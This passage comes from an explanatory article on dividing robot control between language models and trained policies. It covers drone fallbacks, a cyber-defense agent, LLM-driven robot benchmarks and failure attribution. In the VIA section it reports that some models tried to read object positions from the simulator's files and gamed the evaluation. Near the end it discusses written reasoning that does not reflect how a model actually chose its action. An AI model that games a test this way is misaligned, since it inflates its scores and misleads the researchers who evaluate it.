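The controller plans a route to each available fallback, such as another landing site or a holding area. These routes must be identical for the first $K$ steps, where $K$ is the longest time the language model might take to answer. The drone can therefore start moving before it has the answer and still reach whichever fallback the model picks. In practice, the drone usually slows down. The detector can trigger this response but can't choose a fallback, and the language model can choose only among those the controller has kept open.

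In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the language model's chosen fallback every time. A controller that planned fallbacks but ignored the delay succeeded in 23%, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

The simulations assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds, but in hardware tests GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through an answer, and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 meters per second, the drone would fly about 4, 8 and 47 meters during these delays. GPT-4 judged more accurately whether an anomaly was dangerous, scoring 90% against 77% in a text-based test, so engineers have to weigh better answers against a longer period of slow flight.

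$K$ should exceed the average delay, because many answers take longer than average. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen fallback if one was available at the start, the controller's model of the drone's motion is correct, and the answer arrives within $K$ steps. The proof doesn't show that the language model picks the right fallback. They leave open how to choose a fallback automatically when the answer is late.

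### Rapid switching

Asking the language model more often can stop a robot from getting anything done. Suppose either a rag in the drawer or a mop in the closet would work, and the model picks the rag 60% of the time and the mop 40% of the time, with each answer independent. If the robot asks every second and needs 10 seconds to reach the drawer, it gets there without a change of plan only if ten answers in a row favor the rag. The chance of that is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so the robot spends its time turning around.

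*CORAL* (2026), a system for underwater robots, queries a vision-language model only when the robot has nearly reached its target, stops making progress, or repeatedly fails to find a path, whereas an earlier design queried the model at every step. A cooldown enforces a minimum time between queries, except when the robot is stuck, because waiting would only prolong the problem. For the same reason, a rule that a household robot must keep each plan for a minimum time should never delay an emergency stop.

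A second remedy uses two thresholds, as the traffic controller did for its gates. If a policy hands over control whenever its uncertainty exceeds 0.5, readings of 0.52, 0.49 and 0.51 switch control at every step. If it hands over control above 0.6 and takes it back below 0.4, these readings cause no switch. The gap should be wider than the usual noise in the readings, but a gap that is too wide leaves the wrong component in charge for longer.

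Engineers can also require a new plan to beat the current one by more than the loss from switching. When2Ask does not require this. It penalizes queries that leave the plan unchanged, so the asking policy receives no penalty for querying a language model that alternates between the rag and the mop each time. Only slower progress on the task discourages those queries.

### Confidence scores on different scales

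A rule that gives control to the more confident component needs comparable confidence scores. The policy's entropy on the frozen lake runs from 0 to 1.39, while a language model's probability for a word runs from 0 to 1. Two scores that both fall between 0 and 1 may still not be comparable, as was the case with SayCan's learned value before its engineers rescaled it.

Monteiro and colleagues argue that precise calibration matters less when uncertainty only triggers a request for help. Yet their thresholds depended heavily on which language model answered. An automatic search chose thresholds above 0.9 for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to suppress unreliable advice, and below 0.55 for the 1.5-billion and 72-billion models. The researchers suspect that poor calibration affected the mid-sized models' results, and they list better calibration as future work.

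One remedy is to replace each score with a measured success rate. Suppose the language model's choice worked in 60 of 100 cases where its confidence was about 0.9, and the policy's choice worked in 80 of 100 cases where its confidence was about 0.7. The policy's choice is then more likely to work, despite its lower raw score. Both should be tested on the same kind of case, since a policy tested only on easy floors would look better than it is.

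Training can also correct a model's judgment of when it needs help. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), a small language model can call a larger one for help with mathematics. Before training, it tended to call less often on harder problems, with a correlation of −0.32 between difficulty and calls. After training, the correlation was as high as 0.75, and under one setting the model called for help on 20% of the problems in an easier test and 85% in a harder one. A rule learned this way needs no common scale, but it is fitted to the models used in training. If engineers later replace the larger model with a weaker one, the smaller model may keep handing over problems it would now do better to solve itself.

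## Experiments that move control from one component to the other

Engineers who set a rule for handing over control assume they know which component does each job better. Researchers can test this by keeping the task the same and giving a job to a trained policy in one test and to a language model in the next. A 2026 cyber-defense study did this for both the planner and the executor. Anthropic and several robotics groups ran similar experiments in which language models controlled robots at different levels of detail.

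### A network defender with interchangeable parts

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) describes an agent that defends a simulated computer network divided into groups of computers called subnets. In a 100-step episode, the planner picks a subnet to defend every five steps. At every step, the executor can place a decoy there, cut a computer off from the network, or do nothing.

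The attacker follows a script. It scans the network, moves from computer to computer, gains privileges and finally disrupts a server. The *compromise rate* is the percentage of steps on which the attacker successfully moves to another computer, and the *impact rate* is the percentage on which it disrupts the server.

Either job can go to a policy trained by reinforcement learning or to a frozen language model. The researchers trained new policies for each of three networks, which had 15, 100 and 1,010 computers, but did not train the language models on any of them. The table gives the compromise rate and then the impact rate for the system with trained policies in both jobs and for three of the six language models. Trendyol-70B is a model specialized in cybersecurity.

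| Planner | Executor | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | Trained policy | 5.32%, 1.22% | 14.88%, 5.10% | 17.95%, 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained policy | 7.15%, 16.45% | 11.95%, 3.20% | 11.75%, 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.15%, 0.10% | 1.40%, 0.05% | 1.00%, 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | Trained policy | 4.80%, 3.50% | 10.45%, 2.25% | 11.75%, 9.25% |
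| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 2.10%, 0.60% | 2.25%, 0.25% | 1.15%, 0.10% |
| Trendyol-70B | Trained policy | 6.90%, 13.65% | 9.20%, 2.40% | 13.05%, 10.85% |
| Trendyol-70B | Trendyol-70B | 1.30%, 0.05% | 8.70%, 2.80% | 14.45%, 11.60% |

Llama and Qwen nearly stopped the attack on all three networks when they handled both planning and execution, but they helped much less when they only planned. Doppalapudi and colleagues conclude that a language model's planning helps little unless the execution is also good. The difference for Llama and Qwen is large and appears on every network, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But on the large network, Trendyol-70B did slightly worse when it handled both than when it only planned, although it has as many parameters as Llama. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, also did worse there when it handled both, and its impact rate rose from 9.10% to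 14.10%.

#### How much did the planner matter?

Llama, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B have exactly the same scores as planners on the large network. Over 20 episodes (2,000 steps in total), the attacker made 235 successful moves and disrupted the server 185 times against each of them. Other planners got different scores with the same executor, so the executor must respond to the planner's choice at least some of the time. The simplest explanation for the identical scores is that these three planners picked the same subnets, perhaps the same one throughout. If so, their scores aren't evidence that better planning makes little difference.

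On the small network, the trained executor's impact rate depended heavily on the planner, ranging from 0.25% with Foundation-Sec-8B, another cybersecurity model, to 16.45% with Llama. Llama's rate is 13 times that of the all-trained system, so replacing a trained planner with a large language model can make a defender much worse. The executor may have done badly with Llama's choices because it had learned to work with the trained planner's.

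Llama's result could also depend on a few bad episodes. The attacker made 143 successful moves but disrupted the server 329 times, so it often repeated the disruption without needing a new foothold. As few as five of the 20 episodes could account for all 329 disruptions. The study used one random seed, which matched the conditions between systems but didn't show how much the results vary.

Doppalapudi and colleagues did not test a trained planner with a language model as executor, and they list this test as future work. On the large network, replacing the trained planner with a language model cut the impact rate from 15.20% to 9.25%, and then replacing the executor with one as well cut it to 0. If the rate also fell to 0 with a language model executing for the trained planner, the executor would account for the whole improvement. If the rate stayed near 15%, the executor would help only when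 a language model also did the planning. The existing results are consistent with both possibilities. The Electronic Arts study of a language model directing trained skills did not test a language model as executor either.

#### What the scores leave out

A defender could get low compromise and impact rates by disconnecting most of the network. The reward subtracts 10 for cutting off a computer that the attacker hasn't reached, but the study reports neither the rewards nor how many computers each system disconnected. On the large network, the attacker's actions failed or hit a decoy 50% of the time against the all-trained system and 25% of the time when Llama did only the planning. Llama's planning therefore looks worse on this measure but better on compromise and impact rates. The researchers treat the failure rate as a secondary measure because some attacks fail regardless of what the defender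 does.

The all-trained system's figures also seem to come from a different number of steps. Over 2,000 steps, every rate must be a multiple of 0.05 percentage points. The language models' rates all are, but the all-trained system's rates of 5.32% and 14.88% are not. This probably matters little beside a drop from 18% to 1%, but it weakens the claim that all systems faced matched conditions.

The executor's job in this study suits a language model well. It chooses among a few named actions based on alerts that software can turn into text, and the attacker doesn't act again until the executor answers, however long that takes. A robot's executor has to produce numbers, often dozens of times a second, and the robot can fall if they come late.

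### Claude plays robotics: four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve language models from Anthropic and other companies on simulated robots in July 2026. They varied how much of the control each model had:

| Interface | What the language model does | What determines the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Outputs a force or movement at each step | The language model |
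| Programmatic control | Writes a controller in Python | The program |
| Policy control | Gives commands to a pretrained policy or edits its actions | Mostly the policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Writes the reward function and designs the policy and its training | The policy it trained |

The simplest tasks included balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Nearly all the models did better by writing a controller than by training a policy. Training involves more decisions that can go wrong, such as which reward to use and how to divide the available time. Only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a good policy on the pinball task, although it did relatively poorly with the other interfaces.

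For direct control of the legged robots, the researchers paused the simulator while the model produced each command. Real-time control of these robots takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, in which time a robot would need roughly 200 to 400. The results are therefore an upper limit, showing what the models could do if they were hundreds of times faster.

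Even with the pauses, direct control mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Python controllers did better on the four-legged robot. The best one kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor by any method.

Language models have an obvious advantage over people in writing programs. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 connected to a real robot dog's sensors and wrote software to control it. It finished four tasks in under 10 minutes, while two teams of people without robotics expertise took 181 and 361 minutes. The faster team had help from an older Claude model. But Opus 4.7's program couldn't nudge a beach ball back to its starting point, which requires constant small corrections as the ball rolls. None of the tasks involved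 controlling the robot's joints.

#### Direct control of an arm

An arm fixed to a table can't fall over, so slow commands matter less. According to the appendix to *Claude plays robotics*, the simulator kept running while the models worked out the arm's next movement. The models received images and force readings, and output seven numbers for each gripper movement. The 40 tasks came from the LIBERO benchmark and included putting a plate on a stove.

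The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%), and some models never succeeded. But later models were better at reaching and grasping objects, so success rates alone understate the progress.

Part of the difficulty was locating objects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to identify the object at a point and its distance. On a subset of 10 tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and outlines of the objects made little difference, even though they contain similar information. The arm and the model stayed the same, so a low score with one interface is weak evidence about what a model could do with another.

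#### Supervising a VLA

The language models then received a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposes a movement at each step. Each language model can accept, edit or replace the proposal, so it makes the final decision every time, whether or not it is better at the task than MolmoAct.

Every language model did much better with MolmoAct than when it controlled the arm directly. But on the 40 familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, because it replaced good movements too often.

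A short calculation shows why supervising a good policy is hard. Suppose the VLA alone succeeds with probability $p$. The supervisor spoils a fraction $f$ of the attempts that would have succeeded, and rescues a fraction $r$ of those that would have failed. The new success rate is

$$p(1-f) + (1-p)\,r$$

which is higher than $p$ only if

$$\frac{r}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Understanding Robots reports that MolmoAct alone succeeds 86% of the time on LIBERO, so the right-hand side is $0.86/0.14$, or about 6.1. A supervisor that spoils 5% of good attempts must therefore rescue about 31% of bad ones to break even. If the VLA always fails, $p$ is 0 and the supervisor has no good attempts to spoil, so any rescue raises the success rate.

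The second test came close to this case. Berman and colleagues made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed in their trials. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Each model had only 36 attempts, and a single success was enough to beat MolmoAct's score of zero. Mythos Preview's tendency to overrule MolmoAct, which hurt its performance on familiar tasks, may have helped here.

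The researchers also measured how often each model followed MolmoAct's advice, meaning that it passed on the suggested movement with all seven numbers unchanged. On familiar tasks, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed the advice most often, and the Claude models generally followed it more often than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did. On the new tasks, where the advice was bad, Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less often, but Opus 4 and 4.1 followed it about as often as before.

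A high follow rate can therefore mean that a supervisor recognizes good advice or that it accepts everything. How much the rate drops when the advice gets worse is more informative. The measure is also strict, since moving the gripper one millimeter further than advised counts the same as moving it in the opposite direction.

#### Walking with a pretrained gait

In the navigation tests, the language model set the forward, sideways and turning speeds for a pretrained walking policy, and received an image from the front of the robot. The eleven tasks included mazes, searches and returning to the start from memory. Mythos Preview had the highest average score, 54 out of 100, compared with 40 for Opus 4.6. The models often lost track of where the robot was. Adding the robot's heading in degrees to each image helped every model, generally more than extra visual aids did.

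Practice on the same course also helped, but only when the course was easy. After a single practice run, Mythos Preview could plan the full sequence of commands for an L-shaped hallway. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after 20 practice runs.

Tests on a real robot dog produced some of the same mistakes. In one test, the dog had to find a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door, but researchers stopped it before it hit. In another, Opus 4.6 steered using a crosshair drawn on the camera image and treated a trash can as out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair. The dog walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of meters before researchers stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the office corridors.

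A good walking policy doesn't protect against mistakes like these. It carries out a bad command efficiently, so it can get the robot to the glass door faster than a poor policy would. In both cases, the person with the stop button was the only check that worked.

### VIA: previewing each movement

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model test a movement before the robot makes it. The model can move and rotate a virtual gripper in a picture of the scene, check the result from different angles and correct it. Once the position is right, the model sends it to a conventional controller, which moves the real gripper there. The model then receives new images and chooses the next position.

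This lets a model correct many mistakes before they cost a real movement. The researchers compared it with a version in which the same models received the same images but sent each position straight to the controller. The simulated tasks included opening a drawer, fitting a nut onto a peg and balancing two blocks on a third. Each model made 10 attempts at each of six tasks:

| Language model | Success without the preview | Success with VIA | Average cost per success with VIA |
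|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% | $11.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% | $16.30 |
| OpenAI Terra 5.6 | 6.7% | 38.3% | $2.40 |
| OpenAI Sol 5.6 | 25.0% | 73.3% | $2.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100% | $3.20 |

The preview made a large difference for every model except Astra, which missed only four of 60 attempts without it. A gap of four attempts could be chance. Fable 5 was the strongest model tested in the first version of the *VIA* paper (Hu, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2026), posted in July. The revised version includes Astra, which came out in September.

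On a real wheeled robot, Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five tasks. In one task, similar to the spill robot's job, the robot had to pull a wipe from a container and clean a black mark off a table. Astra succeeded all five times. The arm blocked the camera during wiping, so Astra moved the arm aside after a few strokes to check the table. In one attempt, holding the wipe didn't work, so Astra dropped it on the table and pushed it around with the closed gripper. The only failure in the 25 attempts came when the robot gripped a lamp's stem instead of its chain.

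Nobody trained these models on the robot, but the language model still doesn't control everything. It chooses where the gripper ends up, and the controller determines how it gets there. The simulation's controller moves the gripper in a straight line between positions without checking for obstacles. The preview shows the end position, so a glass along the path might go unnoticed. Hu and colleagues suggest a controller that avoids collisions as future work.

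The method is also slow. The researchers allowed up to an hour for most simulated tasks, and say that VIA isn't suitable for catching a ball. They also had to block access to the simulator's files, because some models tried to read objects' exact positions from them. Without that precaution, the success rate could partly reflect reading files instead of interpreting images.

### GPT-6 Astra on other robot tests

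Astra also performed well outside the tasks in *VIA*. Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that tests robots and AI models on real-world tasks, had it place a block in a bowl. Astra succeeded 95% of the time, up from 5% for Fable 5, co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots.

Nvidia's researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, without training it on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives the results for two ways of using it and for two specialized models that Nvidia ran itself:

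| System | Success rate | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 74.8% | About $36.40 per success |
| Astra as a direct policy | 66.3% | About 18.6 seconds per decision, $1.96 per success |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

The best specialized model on the benchmark's public leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia didn't run it in the same evaluation. Astra was clearly more successful, but it took 18.6 seconds per decision, so a cleaning task with 20 decisions would take over six minutes, not counting movement. The continuous session raised success by 8.5 points and multiplied the cost of each success by almost 19.

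The lead is much smaller on RoboDojo, another benchmark. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports an average success rate of 22.48% for Astra, 3.14 points above the best publicly listed policy. On some tasks, Astra succeeded at least 20% of the time while every listed policy was below 5%, and on others the reverse was true. Astra could, for example, pick the mahjong tile that matched an opponent's play. It also moved the camera on its free arm to get a better view of a rack, though the prompt had advised it to look for better views.

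Combining the two kinds of model makes sense because they fail on different tasks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra corrected the target and brought the gripper into a good position before π0.5 took over. The combination succeeded on 48% of attempts at a subset of RoboDojo, a figure that isn't comparable with the average for the full benchmark. This division of control resembles Plan-Seq-Learn's, with Astra in place of the motion planner.

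Astra performed badly when it directly controlled a robot hand that had to turn an object with its fingers, because it struggled to coordinate the contacts. A hybrid succeeded in 5 of 10 trials on tasks for robot hands, after Astra had received guidance from earlier attempts. Astra did much better at navigation, where it followed 92% of route instructions and found 82% of the objects it searched for, though often after long detours.

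Grasping remained a weakness in later tests. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a simulation released by the company Artificial Analysis in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to direct a humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes.

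#### Faster control without a faster model

Some of the delay comes from the software that connects the language model to the robot. Laurente-Ticong also reports a test in which Robocurve changed this software for Astra and left the model alone. The new version let Astra set the speed of movements and send several commands at once. The task was to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms:

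| | Original software | Modified software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model, per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

As with a VLA's chunks, though, Astra can't respond until the sequence ends. The risk is small if the bottle stays where the arm leaves it, but if it rolls, Astra may have to return to shorter sequences and longer waits.

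### Will general models replace specialized executors?

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that language models could soon use robots much as they already use web search or a computer. He accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems. But engineers currently have to do a lot of work to fit a model to each type of robot. A general model running in a data center could control many types, and a software update could connect it to a robot that people already own. Robots could therefore gain new abilities quickly, even if specialized models remain better at any single job.

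He concedes that language models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established systems, especially where mistakes are dangerous, but he expects that both problems can be overcome. He also warns that hackers could exploit the connection between the robot and the model.

OpenAI has since acted on a similar view. According to unwire.hk, it dissolved its robotics team and moved the researchers into its general research group after finding that models such as Astra could control robots directly. The company says it still plans to build a humanoid robot. ETH Zurich's Chong Zhang told Understanding Robots that one large model could become very good at both reasoning and action.

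Princeton's Zeyu Shen disagreed in the same article, saying that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, which would still need a small local model in case its connection failed. Carnegie Mellon's Guanya Shi made a similar point to unwire.hk about models that run on the robot. π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, is much faster than Astra, taking 73 milliseconds to generate one second of motion.

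Specialized models are also becoming more general. The company Generalist showed its GEN-1.5 model a bowl covered with paper and asked it to put a block inside. The model removed the paper first, although nobody had told it to. The next day, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5 could do this too, but it took seven minutes, while GEN-1.5 took seven seconds. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, credits the physical data used to train GEN-1.5, though he has an interest in that explanation, as OpenAI does in the opposite one.

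The two sides disagree less about current robots than about how quickly response times and costs will fall. A general model with a simple controller can already fold a towel or wipe a table, if the owner can wait. To catch a falling glass, the model would need to respond hundreds of times faster, and neither success in a paused simulator nor better scores on slow tasks shows that it will.

A general model could also take over part of the executor's job without running on the robot. Hu and colleagues suggest using VIA to record demonstrations slowly and then training a fast policy on them. But that policy would have to respond on its own if the rag slipped during wiping.

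## Finding which component caused a failure

If a spill-cleaning robot stops while the floor is still wet, any of several components could have caused the failure. The planner may have sent the arm to the wrong tile, the arm may have missed the right tile, or a success check may have classified the wet floor as dry. Each fault needs a different repair. For example, retraining the wiping skill won't help if the planner never calls it.

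### Where failures start

Some plans fail because the scene doesn't allow them. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepThinkVLA, a VLA that writes a few sentences of reasoning before each group of ten motions. In one simulated task, the model wrote that an open drawer was closed and set out to open it, a step that was impossible however good the model was at opening drawers.

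A sound plan can still fail if a skill starts in a situation its training didn't cover. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, trained a policy that uses two mobile arms to close a box. It succeeded 91% of the time on boxes like those in its demonstrations, but 41% of the time on boxes with different sizes and proportions. The same problem can occur at a handover, when one skill leaves the robot in a position that wasn't in the next skill's training. Hösch and colleagues suspected this happened in their video game but didn't measure it.

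DeepThinkVLA also wrongly judged a subgoal complete when it wrote that it was holding a moka pot and should now put it on the stove, although its gripper was empty. VLAs that write no reasoning make the same mistake. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector, shows two of them missing a grasp and then continuing to the placing motion.

Commands can also be out of date when they arrive. Sinha and colleagues' simulated drone usually missed its fallback when the controller ignored the language model's delay. Robot arms face the same risk. In *ARC*, a training recipe from anonymous researchers, a vision-language model in the background refreshes the robot's guidance about once a second, while the policy carries out one-second chunks of 15 motions. Guidance that is one second old when a chunk begins is two seconds old by the last motion, plus the time the model took to write it, and a rag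 can slip out of a gripper much faster than that.

Finally, the motion may not match the reasoning. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that wrote that it needed to pick up the alphabet soup and then grasped the cream cheese. The plan was correct, and the VLA may have grasped well, but it grasped the wrong object.

A failure can belong to several of these classes. If a robot wrongly registers that it is holding a pot, it will start its placing skill with an empty gripper, a situation that may never have come up in the skill's training. To repair the system, engineers need to know which change would have prevented the failure, and they can find that out by experiment.

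### Replacing one component at a time

In a substitution test, engineers replace one component with a perfect or scripted version, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the success rate rises. A person can stand in for a perfect planner by writing out the steps, or for the executor by operating the arm by remote control, as someone did in one of Google DeepMind's tests of its planner.

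Suppose the spill robot's planner writes a correct plan 95% of the time. The plan calls six skills, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. If all these successes are independent, the robot cleans up the spill with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.9^6 \approx 0.505$$

| What engineers replace | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.95 \times 0.9^6$ | 50% |
| The planner, with a perfect one | $1 \times 0.9^6$ | 53% |
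| All six skills, with perfect ones | $0.95 \times 1^6$ | 95% |

Each skill is nearly as reliable as the planner, but the task needs six skills to succeed in a row, so almost all of the possible improvement would come from making the skills more reliable.

The perfect planner raises the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, even though the original planner is wrong 5% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, about 27 fail only because of the plan and 445 only because of a skill. In another 23, the plan is wrong and at least one skill would have failed even with a correct plan. Fixing only one component doesn't prevent those 23 failures, so the two gains in the table add up to less than the total failure rate. If each failure can be labeled with only one cause, the choice of label for those 23 is arbitrary.

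Larger effects also take fewer trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the planner's 3-point effect at the usual significance threshold, engineers would need about 5,500 attempts with each planner. They would need only about a dozen attempts with each set of skills to detect the effect of perfect skills.

#### When the components affect each other

Multiplying the components' success rates assumes that one component's success doesn't change another's chances. Real robots violate this assumption in several ways, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

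If half of all kitchens are dark, and each skill works 99% of the time in well-lit kitchens but 81% of the time in dark ones, the average for each skill is still 90%. But the whole task succeeds 58% of the time instead of 50%, because the failures cluster in the dark kitchens.

Handovers between skills can make a task fail more often than tests of the individual skills suggest. Suppose a robot must use six skills in sequence, and each works 90% of the time from a tidy starting position but only 80% of the time from wherever the previous skill left the robot. If only the first skill gets a tidy start, the task succeeds about 29% of the time. Engineers who tested every skill from a tidy start would measure 90% for each and miss the problem.

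In the example, the planner also cannot respond to a failure. If it detects each failure and retries the skill once, each skill succeeds $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the time, and the task succeeds 89% of the time with the same skills. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is reasonable after a missed grasp but not after the robot knocks over a bucket. A better planner could therefore raise the task's success rate by 3 or 39 percentage points, depending on whether it can retry failed skills.

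Trained components may also have adapted to each other, which could explain why the cyber-defense executor did badly with some of its new planners. So if success falls after one component is replaced, that doesn't prove the new component is worse at its own task.

Engineers can check whether the planner and the skills interact by testing all four combinations of ordinary and perfect versions. If the two components are independent, a perfect planner multiplies the success rate by $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, with either set of skills. If the factor is clearly different with perfect skills, the components interact, and engineers can't determine how much each one contributes to the failures by replacing only one of them.

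Each class of failure calls for its own substitution:

| Suspected cause | What to substitute | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The scene doesn't allow the plan | A plan from a person who can inspect the scene | Success rises |
| A skill starts in an unfamiliar state | A familiar starting position, set by hand before each skill | Success rises |
| A check wrongly counts a subgoal as complete | The simulator's exact state, or a person's judgment | Success rises |
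| Commands arrive too late | A simulator that pauses while the planner answers | Success rises |
| The motion doesn't follow the reasoning | Correct reasoning, then nonsense | Success is about the same with both |

### Whether written reasoning governs the motion

Engineers may not be able to find the mistake behind a failure by reading the reasoning a VLA writes down, because that text is direct evidence only about the part of the computation that produced it. The model generates each motion from the camera image, the instruction and its own text, and it can rely on any of them. If the image was usually enough to predict the demonstrators' motions, training did little to make the model use the text.

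#### Replacing the text

Karnik and colleagues tested this by substitution. They ran DeepThinkVLA on the same 100 simulated episodes several times, replacing or editing its reasoning before it generated each chunk of motions:

| Text the model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning, with actions reversed (such as "release" for "grasp") | 91% |
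| Gibberish | 90% |
| No reasoning | 91% |

With 100 episodes, real differences of up to about 10 points could go undetected, but a robot that followed its text should have performed very badly when "grasp" was changed to "release". The edits changed between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands, so the text had some effect. But gibberish changed about as many commands as correct reasoning did, so the text disturbed the robot's motion but its meaning did not direct it.

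Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's stated intentions to grasp or release with how the gripper moved. Over the next ten motions, the gripper moved as intended in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and didn't detectably move in 76.1%. These figures probably overstate the mismatch. A robot can intend to pick up a pot while its arm is still on the way there, so a still gripper doesn't necessarily contradict the intention. The count also relies on keywords, so if the filter matched "open the drawer" as an intention to open the gripper, it would count closing the gripper on the handle as a contradiction.

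The researchers then tried to improve the robot by correcting its reasoning. They trained a separate model, TRUST, to predict from partly written text whether the finished reasoning would be correct, and to steer the VLA towards better words when an error was likely. This raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%. But over 1,509 episodes, task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

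#### A test in which the same model followed its text

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from DeepThinkVLA's. They used ten tasks that share a single scene, so the image can't reveal which task the robot should do. They corrupted the instruction by swapping the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". In one condition, the model reasoned from the corrupted instruction. In the other, it received the same instruction along with the reasoning it would have written for the correct one.

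With a corrupted instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points in a test whose analysis the researchers had fixed in advance. Success was still 38 points lower than in undisturbed runs, while the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The corrupted instruction had therefore lowered success by about 86 points, and the correct reasoning recovered a little over half of that. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the instruction correct but swapped the object names in the reasoning, which lowered success by 20.8 points.

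The two studies are easier to reconcile if the text matters mainly when it supplies information the model can't get elsewhere. In Karnik and colleagues' tests the instruction was always correct, and in many tasks of this kind the scene also narrows down the goal. That may be why their own edits to object names made no difference. The text may also influence which object the arm reaches for more than when the gripper closes. RT-2's web data had a similarly limited effect.

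Other models depend more on their reasoning. Karnik and colleagues also tested Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA for driving. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text about the arrow, the planned path changed and the car slowed towards a stop. Steering the reasoning with TRUST cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult simulated drives. On the full set of 888, the drop from 16.2% to 15.3% could have been due to chance.

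#### Reasoning that helps without explaining

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves what the model does, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it chose its action. Text can have either property without the other. On 200 scenes, they compared versions of an Alpamayo model from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where a human annotator found its reasoning unchanged or worse. Reinforcement learning had rewarded better driving, and some of the improvement evidently didn't come from the reasoning text.

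Checking that a model's written reasoning fits the scene and the action isn't enough to find the cause of a failure. The reasoning has to fit both if the model acts on it, but a model can also compute its action separately and still write a plausible justification. An engineer who finds a consistent log can rule out some faults, but still doesn't know what caused the robot's arm to move.

Changing the scene is a stronger test. If a car gives a fallen tree as its reason for changing lanes, it should stay in its lane when researchers remove the tree from the image. If the spill robot writes that it will wipe by the fridge because there is juice on the floor, engineers can edit the juice out of the camera image. If the arm still goes to the fridge, the juice wasn't the reason.

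#### Making the motion match the plan

Wu and colleagues accept that the motion may not match the text, so they check the motion before the robot executes it. In their system, SEAL, a vision-language-action (VLA) model writes a plan and then proposes ten motion sequences for it. The software simulates each one, and a vision-language model, GPT-4o, judges whether the final image fits the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

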